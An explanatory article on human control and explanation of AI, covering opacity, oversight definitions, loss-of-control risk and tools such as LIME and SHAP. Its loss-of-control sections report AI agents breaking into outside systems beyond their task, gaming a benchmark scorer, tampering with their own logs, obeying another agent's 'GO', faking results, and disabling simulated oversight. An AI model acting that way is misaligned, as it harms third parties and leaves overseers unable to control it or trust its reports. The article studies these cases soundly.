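# Human control and explanation of advanced AI: why both are hard and what methods exist

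## What are the problems of control and explanation?

Human control of artificial intelligence is people's power to determine what an AI system does, including to correct or stop it. An explanation of an AI system is an account of why it produced a particular output, in a form that suits the person asking. The two problems tend to come up together because they share a cause. Engineers train modern AI systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and training produces a working program without a description of how it works. These systems also work on their own for increasingly long stretches, which leaves people fewer chances to step in.

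In September 2026, the Axios news column *Behind the Curtain* reported that leading developers admit they cannot fully control their AI because they do not fully understand it. It also reported that every leading laboratory now has a team trying to work out what its own models are doing. It is somewhat doubtful that the lack of understanding explains the lack of control, because people control some machines that nobody can explain and lose control of others that they understand perfectly well.

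### Two examples

A bank uses a model (a trained AI program) to score loan applications. The model takes in a few dozen facts about an applicant, such as income, existing debts and missed payments, and returns one number, the estimated chance that the applicant will repay. The bank refuses the loan if this number is below a cut-off.

The bank has fairly good control over the model in this case. It can switch the model off and go back to human underwriters. A loan officer with the authority can overrule a single refusal, and the bank's data scientists can move the cut-off or train a replacement. The applicant can only complain. The bank is less able to explain the model's decisions. The loan officer sees only a number. The data scientists can see everything inside the model but may still be unable to tell a refused applicant what in her application led to the refusal.

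Suppose a software company asks an agent, a model that takes actions over many steps, to fix a fault in its product. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers usually build agents by surrounding a model with "scaffolding", meaning tools such as a memory, a web browser or a computer interface, plus the code that connects them. The company's agent reads files, writes a change, runs it, checks the result and tries again, perhaps hundreds of times in an afternoon.

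The engineer who started the agent can stop it if she is watching and realises that something is wrong. The company can also cut off the agent's access to live systems. Neither step undoes what the agent has already done. In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, cites this incident as an example of irreversible harm that users had not anticipated.

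The agent leaves much more evidence of why it acted than the loan model does. There is a log of its commands, and often a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. That reasoning may not be the real reason it acted, and there can be too much of it for people to review. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents that had been given a coding benchmark to solve attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Investigators later found a passage of reasoning where one agent noted that the attack was outside its task and that it should carry on. But according to Axios, there was so much evidence that the investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

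### How a trained model reaches an output

In an ordinary program, a rule such as "refuse if debts exceed half of income" sits in the code for any programmer to read. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, has no such line. It consists of simple arithmetic units, called neurons, in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies some fixed function to the total. A common choice of function turns negative totals into zero, so that the neuron computes

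$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$

where the $x$'s are the incoming numbers, the $w$'s are the weights and $b$ is the constant. The result, $a$, is the neuron's activation.

Suppose that one neuron in the loan model takes only income and debt as inputs, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with weights of 1.5 and −2 and a constant of zero. For an applicant with income of 0.6 and debt of 0.3, the total is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and the neuron passes on 0.3. For an applicant with the same income but debt of 0.8, the total is 0.9 − 1.6 = −0.7, and the neuron passes on 0. The weights are part of the model, so they were the same for both applicants, but the activations differed because the model computes them anew from each input.

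Training is the process that sets the weights. It goes roughly like this:

1. The developers start the weights at random values, so the first scores are worthless.
2. The training program feeds in an old application whose outcome the bank already knows, and measures the error $L$ between the model's score and what happened.
3. For every weight, it calculates whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller, and moves the weight a little in the helpful direction: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
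4. It repeats this with other applications, a great many times, until the scores stop improving.

Training produced both the weight of −2 on debt and the neuron that compares income with debt, without anyone choosing them, because they happened to reduce the error.

The model inside the coding agent is made in much the same way, at a vastly larger scale. Its developers first train it on billions or trillions of examples of text and other content, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They then refine it, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the training process rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. For code, the reward can depend on an automatic check, such as whether the program passes its tests. The developers choose what earns the reward but not how the model earns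 it. Alex Mallen, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, told Axios that, compared with designing ordinary software, "you're sort of growing it".

Someone who has every weight in a network still cannot simply read off the reason for a decision. This is possible with the single neuron above, where debt counts against the applicant and income counts in her favour. But the next layer's inputs are the activations of neurons that nobody gave a meaning to, so a weight of 0.7 between two such neurons cannot be explained in terms of loans. The effect of debt on the score also varies. Once the example neuron has dropped to zero, more debt does not change its output, while for a different applicant every extra pound matters.

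If a model refuses an application, an engineer with all the model's weights and the application form can recompute the refusal exactly. This accounts for the whole calculation, but it does not tell the applicant which facts mattered or what would have changed the result. An auditor may want to know something else, such as whether the model uses postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity. The answers to these questions depend on the weights, but finding them takes further work.

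### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when people cannot tell why it produced a given output. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company hides how its system works to protect a commercial advantage or to keep people from gaming it. The second is lack of expertise, since most people affected by an algorithm cannot read or write code. The third is the nature and scale of machine learning itself. A procedure that optimises over very many variables need not divide up a problem as a person would. Burrell gives the example of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might look for a horizontal bar or a closed loop, but the network's inner units did not correspond to such features.

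Full disclosure would remove only secrecy. If the bank published its model's weights, code and training data, most applicants still would not understand them. They could take the files to an expert, but the expert would then face the opacity that comes from machine learning itself.

Anyone can download the weights of many advanced models. *Singapore Consensus 2026* acknowledges that these open-weight models are easier to study, but even with all the weights, researchers still have to run experiments to find out how the models work. Secrecy is a further obstacle, because outside experts can't study a model they aren't allowed to see. The public knows little about how companies develop, safeguard and evaluate most of the leading models, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out those that companies use only internally.

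### Control, oversight, explanation and interpretability

In engineering, control usually means managing a running system so that it achieves a desired outcome despite disturbances. This often relies on feedback, as when a thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the target, and adjusts the heating. Human control of AI is somewhat broader because it includes the power to set the system's aim and to shut it down.

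Human oversight means people watching a system's operation and intervening when they judge it necessary. How it differs from control is disputed. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) complain that regulators and researchers use the two words interchangeably, and propose distinguishing them by timing and level. They borrow a definition of control from the management literature, "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and say that it acts directly on the system before or during operation. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance. Control aims to prevent failures, while oversight aims to detect them, repair the damage or create incentives to avoid the next one.

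In this usage, confining the coding agent to a sealed test environment is control, while a quarterly review of refused loans and an applicant's right to appeal to a human are oversight. The distinction matters because a bank that reviews its refusals every quarter can truthfully claim to have oversight while having nothing in place to stop a bad decision today. Manheim and Homewood argue that developers can test code changes written by AI but cannot meaningfully watch them in real time, because even people actively working on a complex system often do not understand what a change will do.

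Their distinction between control and oversight is not entirely clear-cut. They also recognise "active oversight", in which a person monitors a system as it runs and triggers a control when something goes wrong. They admit that a quality inspector at the end of an automated production line could count as part of the controlled system or as an overseer outside it, depending on where management draws the boundary.

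Other researchers draw the line elsewhere or do not draw it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that includes both monitoring and intervention. Under this definition, a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient in real time is doing oversight, and so is a designer who retrains the system months later. This broad sense is the more common one, so when a system is described as "subject to human oversight", it is worth checking whether people can stop it or only review what it did afterwards.

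Explanation and interpretability overlap in a similar way but differ in a useful respect, though many writers treat them as synonyms. An explanation is for a particular audience, and the refused applicant, the regulator and the engineer looking for a bug need different accounts of the same score. Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour, and its findings may mean nothing to the applicant. A bank can produce an explanation of sorts without examining those workings, by changing the facts on the form and seeing how the score moves.

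### Understanding without control, and control without understanding

Gaube and colleagues point out that intervening requires both the understanding to recognise that action is needed and the causal influence to carry it out. A person can have either without the other.

People can understand a system and still be unable to control it. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) gives the example of a car that may run into a wall before its driver can react to what she sees. Engineers understand cars thoroughly and the driver knows what the brake does, so a better explanation of the car would not save her. Open-weight models raise a related difficulty. Their copies spread irreversibly, so a developer who came to understand its model completely after release still could not recall them.

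AlphaFold, the opposite case, is a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well, but its weights are no easier to read than those of any other large network. *Singapore Consensus 2026* nevertheless classes it as easy to control, because it is highly capable in one narrow domain, cannot turn to other tasks and takes no actions of its own. A biologist who doubts a prediction can ignore it or check it in the laboratory. According to the same paper, the hardest systems to control combine autonomy, generality and high capability. The loan model is about as easy to control as AlphaFold, but the coding agent is considerably harder, so it may not be controllable without insight into its workings.

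### From Wiener to DARPA

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, argued against a popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in, and that people can therefore always interfere with it. His counterexample was a checkers program that learned from the record of past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed it. He wrote that such programming leaves the designer and operator without an effective understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions.

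Wiener saw that this was also a problem of control, and compared it to locomotor ataxia. A patient with this condition may have sound muscles but, like a paralysed patient, cannot stand up, because he no longer feels the position of his body. People in charge of a fast machine may likewise have a working off switch but not know until too late that they should use it. Wiener therefore warned that if we cannot efficiently interfere with a machine once we have started it, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. He worried mainly about speed. He allowed that people might in principle come to understand any machine, but feared that it would take them too long.

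For a while, the most prominent AI programs were expert systems, which were much easier to question than Wiener's checkers player. Researchers built them from the 1970s onwards to draw conclusions from rules supplied by human specialists. For example, MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections, had a rule that if an organism is gram-negative and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on the program's scale of certainty) that it is *Neisseria*. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN prompts the doctor to say whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program prints in English the rule it is applying and the conditions already established. A second WHY displays the larger goal that the rule serves. Typing HOW shows the evidence for a fact, which in one instance is the doctor's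 own answer to question 11.

MYCIN's explanation feature began as a debugging tool. A command called RULE displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and MYCIN's developers recalled in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that they realised an English version would partly justify the program's questions to doctors. They were also encouraged by a 1973 essay by Gorry, another medical AI researcher, who wanted programs to lay out their steps so that an expert could correct them. Explanation was therefore partly meant to support control. The rule MYCIN displayed was the same one that drove its conclusion, so an expert who disagreed with it could have it changed, whereas the loan model has no such rule to display.

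Even so, MYCIN's explanations disappointed some users. The program could show a rule but not explain why it was true, because it lacked the underlying medical reasons, which its developers called "support knowledge". This was a serious shortcoming for students, who did not already know the rules.

Rule-based systems in general proved too brittle for the real world, and the methods that overtook them learned from data and were opaque. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, responded in May 2017 with a four-year programme in explainable AI. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes an apparent trade-off behind the programme, in which the most accurate methods, such as deep neural networks, are often the least explainable, while easily explained ones, such as decision trees, are often the least accurate. They call their graph of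 this trade-off notional, so it shows expert opinion rather than measurements. Of the eleven teams that built systems, some altered neural networks to learn more explainable features, some worked on models with a more readable structure, and some treated the model as a black box and inferred a simpler approximation from its behaviour. Another team studied the psychology of explanation.

DARPA wanted explanations for the intelligence analyst or drone operator who has to act on a system's output. It defined explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. The programme tested explanations by comparing users who received them with users who did not. Users were supposed to be able to answer questions such as "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?" The framework for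 judging the results covers satisfaction, understanding, task performance and trust, but Gunning and Aha list correctability in it as "extra credit".

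## Why is loss of control taken seriously?

DARPA's programme assumed that a person would act on the system's output. But an agent carries out its own actions, so if it pursues the wrong aim, it may do damage before anyone has asked for an explanation. In the extreme case, called loss of control, an AI system acts outside anyone's control, and regaining control is hard or impossible. Experts disagree enormously about how likely this is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some think it is implausible, while others think it could lead to human extinction.

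Regulators already treat loss of control as a standard risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it is one of four risks that developers must always assess under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

### What counts as loss of control

The EU code defines the risk broadly, as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a much narrower definition, which covers only cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible".

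Whether loss of control has already happened depends on which definition is used. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, discuss a coding agent that wiped a company's production database despite instructions to change nothing. The case arguably fits the EU's definition, because nobody could reliably direct the agent, but it does not fit the safety report's, because people regained control easily.

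Stix and colleagues used the safety report's 2025 edition, which referred to "no clear path to regaining control". They pointed out that this wording left unclear whether loss of control included cases where recovery was possible but extremely costly. The 2026 wording includes those cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response scheme on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" recovery, which is sensible because an emergency team can do little once recovery is impossible.

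Stix and colleagues prefer to speak of degrees, and propose three:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

They put the line between the lower two degrees at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. This is a threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 to decide when a cyberattack on data becomes a national-level event, adjusted for inflation.

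To see what researchers have in mind when they talk about loss of control, they went through 130 works and found 40 relevant scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to cost. The estimates ran from $30 billion to $550 trillion. To fit these on one graph, they gave each scenario a score of

$100 \times \log_{10}(\text{cost in dollars}) \,/\, \log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})$

On this scale, the $1.4 billion line is at 62 and the least costly scenario is at about 71, so all the concrete scenarios in the literature are well above Deviation. Four of them end in extinction. The graph's axes are severity and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt, but Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both. The second axis therefore adds no information, and the three degrees are more useful as vocabulary than as a measurement.

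### The argument from unintended aims

Alan Turing and I. J. Good, like Wiener, worried about machines escaping human control long before anyone had built a capable one. The modern argument goes roughly like this:

1. Training may give a system aims that its developers did not intend.
2. Almost any aim is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running and has plenty of resources.
3. A capable enough system could therefore gather resources, resist correction and succeed.
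4. People will give such systems enough access to make this possible.

A system has an "aim" in this sense if its behaviour tends towards some outcome across a range of circumstances, whether or not it is conscious or has desires.

There is good evidence that training can produce unintended aims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways this happens. In goal misspecification, developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that its answers were correct, without making them more accurate. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong aim from its training examples. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Going to that spot had earned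 the same reward as getting the coin on every training level, so more training on those levels could not have separated the two aims.

The claim about resources and interruption usually goes by the name of instrumental convergence, because very different aims converge on the same intermediate steps. Suppose that the coding agent has a probability $p$ of fixing the fault if it keeps running, and a lower probability $q$ that the fault gets fixed if someone stops it. If success is worth 1 and avoiding interruption costs $c$, then an agent that considers nothing except the fault does better by avoiding interruption whenever

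$c < p - q$

The same inequality applies whether the task is to book a flight or prove a theorem, and it holds even if the agent does not value its own survival.

This claim describes what would be useful to an agent, and real agents may not act on it. An agent may not plan far enough ahead to see the benefit. If its aim includes stopping when asked, resisting would defeat that aim. Researchers have tested models directly for resistance to shutdown, with mixed implications. Evidence of agents gathering resources is more recent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in the July breach of Hugging Face, some of the company's agents stopped working on their own tasks and went after credentials, information and access that might be useful to the group. But they were taking a hacking test, which consists mostly of gaining access, so the incident is weaker evidence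 about agents that do other work.

Whether a system could escape human control depends on its capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, lists several relevant ones, including deceiving people, evading oversight, carrying out long plans and copying itself to other computers. It found early signs of these in laboratories. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, and one model copied what researchers had presented as its own weights to a new server. The report also judged that agents still reliably failed on longer tasks and could not operate for as long as loss of control would require. That judgement was out of date by July, when OpenAI's agents kept up a coordinated intrusion for days. No agent has yet held out against people who knew what it was doing and were determined to stop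 it.

The premise about access depends on what developers and their customers choose to do. They decide how critical an agent's surroundings are, what it can reach and what it may do there, and they have commercial reasons to allow more. Stix and colleagues expect this to lead eventually to a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have so much access that a single trigger would be enough to cause a loss of control. They add that the trigger could be an ordinary malfunction, so a complete solution to misalignment would not remove the danger. A person could also deliberately direct a system to undermine control. Control could therefore be lost even without the unintended aims in the argument, which are the most discussed cause.

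Since the argument needs all four premises, moderate disagreement about each one leads to much larger disagreement about the conclusion. If the premises are treated as independent, someone who gives each a probability of 0.8 would put the conclusion at $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$, while someone who gives each 0.3 would put it at $0.3^4 \approx 0.008$. These numbers are illustrative, and the premises are surely not independent, but an effect like this probably explains much of the spread in expert opinion.

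### Losing control gradually

People could also lose control without any system resisting them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts "passively ceding control" as loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* excludes this from its discussion of loss of control and covers similar scenarios partly under human autonomy. Stix and colleagues also leave it out because they consider it too uncertain.

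The bank with the loan model could lose control in this way if it closed its underwriting department to save money. For a year or two, it could hire the underwriters back. After ten years, they would have retired, the bank would be handling far more applications than people could read, and its competitors would have cut their costs in the same way. The bank could still switch the model off, but it would go out of business if it did.

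Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose control of whole societies. According to the summary in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), incentives could pull the economy, culture and states away from what people want, until humans cannot "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Part of the worry is that institutions serve people because they need people's work, spending and support, and they will need less of these as AI does more.

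Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that this requires the ability to revise one's goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to handle disturbances, and subordinate parts whose goals fit those of the whole. AI could damage any of these for humans without gaining control of anything itself. The bank in the example has lost some of its capacity to intervene, even though the model has no aims concerning the bank.

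Chin and colleagues accept that, under a definition this wide, the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time and does not require anything close to superintelligence. That makes gradual loss of control more plausible but less specific to AI. Societies have depended on railways and electricity grids without losing the ability to govern them, so anyone making this argument has to show that AI is different, presumably because it takes over decisions as well as work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a gradual loss as more likely than a sudden one. The support for this is mostly reasoning and analogy, although the investigators of the Hugging Face breach did have to hand much of their analysis to AI agents they distrusted.

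### The incidents of 2026

In May 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some in which they faked results or tried to hide what they had done.

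The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was far larger. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. The dates below come from OpenAI's account and from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

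- **12 May:** During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents in an internal OpenAI service. The service gradually becomes a message board.
- **Late May:** An OpenAI team notices an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access. The people who later handle the security response do not grasp the significance of this.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the agents and decide that the evaluation can continue.
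- **4 to 8 July:** Heavy agent activity knocks out the service. OpenAI rebuilds it and restarts its tests, and agents set up a new board.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses an intrusion. The next day OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data is affected.
- **19 and 20 July:** Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, which have by now also broken into its internal systems. It goes public on 21 July.

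OpenAI thus first noticed something eight days after its agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers and 68 days after the first note. Axios reported that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI said its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

METR and Redwood Research investigated the week from 7 to 13 July at OpenAI's request and identified 1,200 agents that had used the message board, 700 of which took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents had already found a way to produce the benchmark's answers without solving the problems. They spent most of their effort on making the automatic scorer accept those answers as legitimate, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly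 to learn how the scorer worked. They also tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions. None of this was necessary, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had reached its answer.

OpenAI blamed its training and its precautions. In one training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for unintended ways to finish a task, and training sometimes rewarded them when this worked. Some of the ExploitGym tasks may also be impossible, but the agents hardly ever gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI could trace the behaviour back to what it had rewarded, which is fairly direct support for the premise about unintended aims.

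Some agents read the message board, wrote in their reasoning that the activity there was unethical, and took no part. One agent stopped because the attack was outside its task, then resumed after another agent posted "GO". OpenAI concluded that its models were too ready to accept instructions from one another.

OpenAI had not applied the safeguards from its public products to these tests. It later found that adding the ordinary ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but this is weaker evidence because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. It now requires such monitoring for all training and testing in which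 models of this class use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and put its largest planned training run on hold.

The agents had outside targets besides Hugging Face. On 9 July, according to OpenAI, an agent looking for ExploitGym solutions broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. It found nothing helpful there, but it gained a base for later attacks. Agents also got into a user's account on another, unnamed service.

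Axios reported that in the weeks after the attack involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta said their own models had also hacked real-world systems during testing before release.

The Hugging Face breach fits the EU's broad definition, since OpenAI had failed to direct its models reliably, but it does not fit the safety report's definition. OpenAI ended the breach by stopping the test runs and locking away the model's weights. The agents had reached the internet, but *On the Loose* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that their weights never left OpenAI's computers. The agents therefore always depended on machines that OpenAI could switch off. The Institute for Security and Technology's warning scale runs from 0, normal operation, to 5, where control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures do not work. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen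 Is Happening* lists the breach among its indications, meaning documented evidence that worrying patterns are occurring in practice, but corrective measures did work in this case once OpenAI knew they were needed.

The agents were apparently trying to get a good mark on a test, and lasting power was irrelevant to that goal. What Stix and colleagues call a strict catastrophe would require agents that kept evading people after being discovered, and the breach provides almost no evidence about that. It does provide evidence against some sceptics' expectation that monitoring would identify and prevent dangerous behaviour, because one of the world's leading AI companies missed or misread the signs for weeks.

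### The sceptics' case

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known sceptical position in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools, and they reject the idea that AI is like a separate species. They think people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this does not require drastic measures. In their view, systems have to do well on minor tasks before anyone trusts them with important ones, so a system that pursues its goals in absurd or destructive ways will fail early, while the stakes are low.

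They recommend policies that reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb shocks from any source. They warn that drastic interventions designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. Even people who doubt the rest of their case have good reason to accept this part, because resilience is useful under either view.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It agrees with much of the essay's policy advice, though for nearly opposite reasons. The Hugging Face breach in July raises a more specific difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor. Unreliable systems are supposed to fail harmlessly in early testing, but this breach happened during a test and affected a company that was not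 taking part in it.

Other sceptics object to how people describe the breach. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* points out that "1,200 agents" suggests 1,200 independent systems, when it was essentially one model run 1,200 times, which gives the same tendencies many chances to appear. This is a fair correction to talk of a machine uprising, but it isn't very reassuring, since companies do run their models thousands of times at once, and copies of one model are likely to share its faults. A commentary in Lawfare adds that alarm about the breach can also advertise a powerful product, though it does not accuse OpenAI of staging anything. That is a reason to prefer the outside investigators' account to the company's, although they too relied on transcripts that OpenAI supplied.

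The most practical objection comes from Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she argues that the company neglected basic engineering practices that "could have perfectly prevented this incident", and that talk of autonomous machines helps it to escape responsibility. OpenAI's own report supports much of this, given the missing safeguards and the alert that staff set aside in June. But other researchers think that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Poor security and the agents' behaviour can both explain the incident, because a secure test environment would have contained the agents without changing what they were trying to do. Even if Khlaaf is right that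 ordinary precautions would have been enough, OpenAI had strong reasons to take them and did not, and the argument for taking loss of control seriously rests partly on the risk of such failures.

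## How are single predictions explained, and are the explanations right?

The investigators of the Hugging Face breach could read the agents' written reasoning. The bank's loan model produces no such record, so anyone who wants to know why it refused a particular applicant has to work that out afterwards.

Researchers have built several tools for explaining single predictions. Many of them need only the model's scores for altered applications. Their explanations fit into a few lines that a bank could send to the applicant. It is harder to tell whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the score. The evidence on faithfulness is fairly discouraging for the most popular tools.

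### Fitting a simple model around one case

A complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case, much as a winding road looks straight over a few metres. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), relies on this. To explain one prediction, it does the following:

1. It makes a large number of altered copies of the case, each with some of the details removed.
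2. It runs every copy through the model and records the output.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is higher the closer the copy is to the original.
4. It fits a linear model with only a handful of inputs to the weighted results.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$

where $f$ is the model, $g$ is a candidate from the simple models $G$, $\pi_x$ is the weighting by closeness to the case $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the error of $g$ as a stand-in for $f$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity.

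An example in the LIME paper shows why this approach is useful. A classifier sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and got 94% right on posts it had not seen in training. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the data that would be useless elsewhere, and its accuracy did not reveal this.

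Ribeiro and colleagues also describe where LIME fails. If the model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, no linear model will fit. The explanation also depends on which details are removed. LIME explains image classifiers by greying out patches of the picture, which cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", since every patch is sepia. Someone also has to choose how quickly the weights fall off with distance, and there is no principled rule for choosing.

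### Sharing out the credit

SHAP is a form of feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for one prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the shares on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides winnings among players who cooperated.

In words, the recipe is to reveal the inputs one at a time, note how far the prediction moves when each one is revealed, and average those movements over every possible order. In symbols, the share of input $i$ is

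$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$

Here $N$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a set of inputs already revealed, and $v(S)$ is the average prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

Suppose the loan model uses only income and debt, and the bank converts the model's score into a risk of default. The applicant's risk is 0.8. The table gives the predicted risk at each stage for two comparison groups.

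| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input known | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Income only | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Debt only | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Both known | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Income's share** | **0.30** | **0.05** |
| **Debt's share** | **0.20** | **0.15** |

With the first group, revealing income first raises the risk by 0.2, from 0.3 to 0.5. Revealing it second raises the risk by 0.4, from 0.4 to 0.8. The average is 0.3. Debt adds 0.1 when revealed first and 0.3 when revealed second, an average of 0.2. The two shares add up to 0.5, the whole gap between 0.3 and 0.8.

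SHAP needs a comparison group because the model cannot run with one of its two inputs blank. It fills the blank with values from other people, called the background data, and averages the results. The first column might come from all the bank's customers and the second from people it recently refused. With the second group, income moves the risk by 0 or 0.1 and debt by 0.1 or 0.2, so debt now matters three times as much as income, even though the model, the applicant and her score are unchanged.

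Both rankings are valid, because one explains the difference between her and a typical customer and the other explains the difference between her and other refused applicants. A letter that names income as the main reason therefore also needs to name the comparison group. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) states that changing the background data (the comparison group) changes the distribution that SHAP is approximating. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tables of data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally shift the result.

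Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only shares with three attractive properties. The shares add up to the prediction, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. This proof is a large part of SHAP's appeal, but the shares are unique only once someone has defined $v$. They also depend on how the inputs are represented. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a 22-year-old whose age had a noticeable share. That share became negligible when the researchers recorded ages in ranges, because 22 no longer stood out.

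With 30 inputs there are more than a billion sets $S$, so SHAP usually estimates the shares from a sample of them, which adds some random variation.

### What would have changed the decision

The refused applicant may care less about shares of credit than about what to do next. A counterfactual explanation tells her, for example, that with 5,000 more income the bank would have granted the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), as a way to help people understand decisions, contest them and alter future ones. The computer searches for the smallest change $v$ to her application $x$ that gives a different decision $c$:

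$\min_v \|v\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x+v) \neq c(x)$

Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the altered application. But which change counts as smallest depends on how the bank compares a pound of income with a pound of debt. If £2,000 less debt would also have been enough, the bank has to decide whether to tell her about the change in income, the change in debt, or both.

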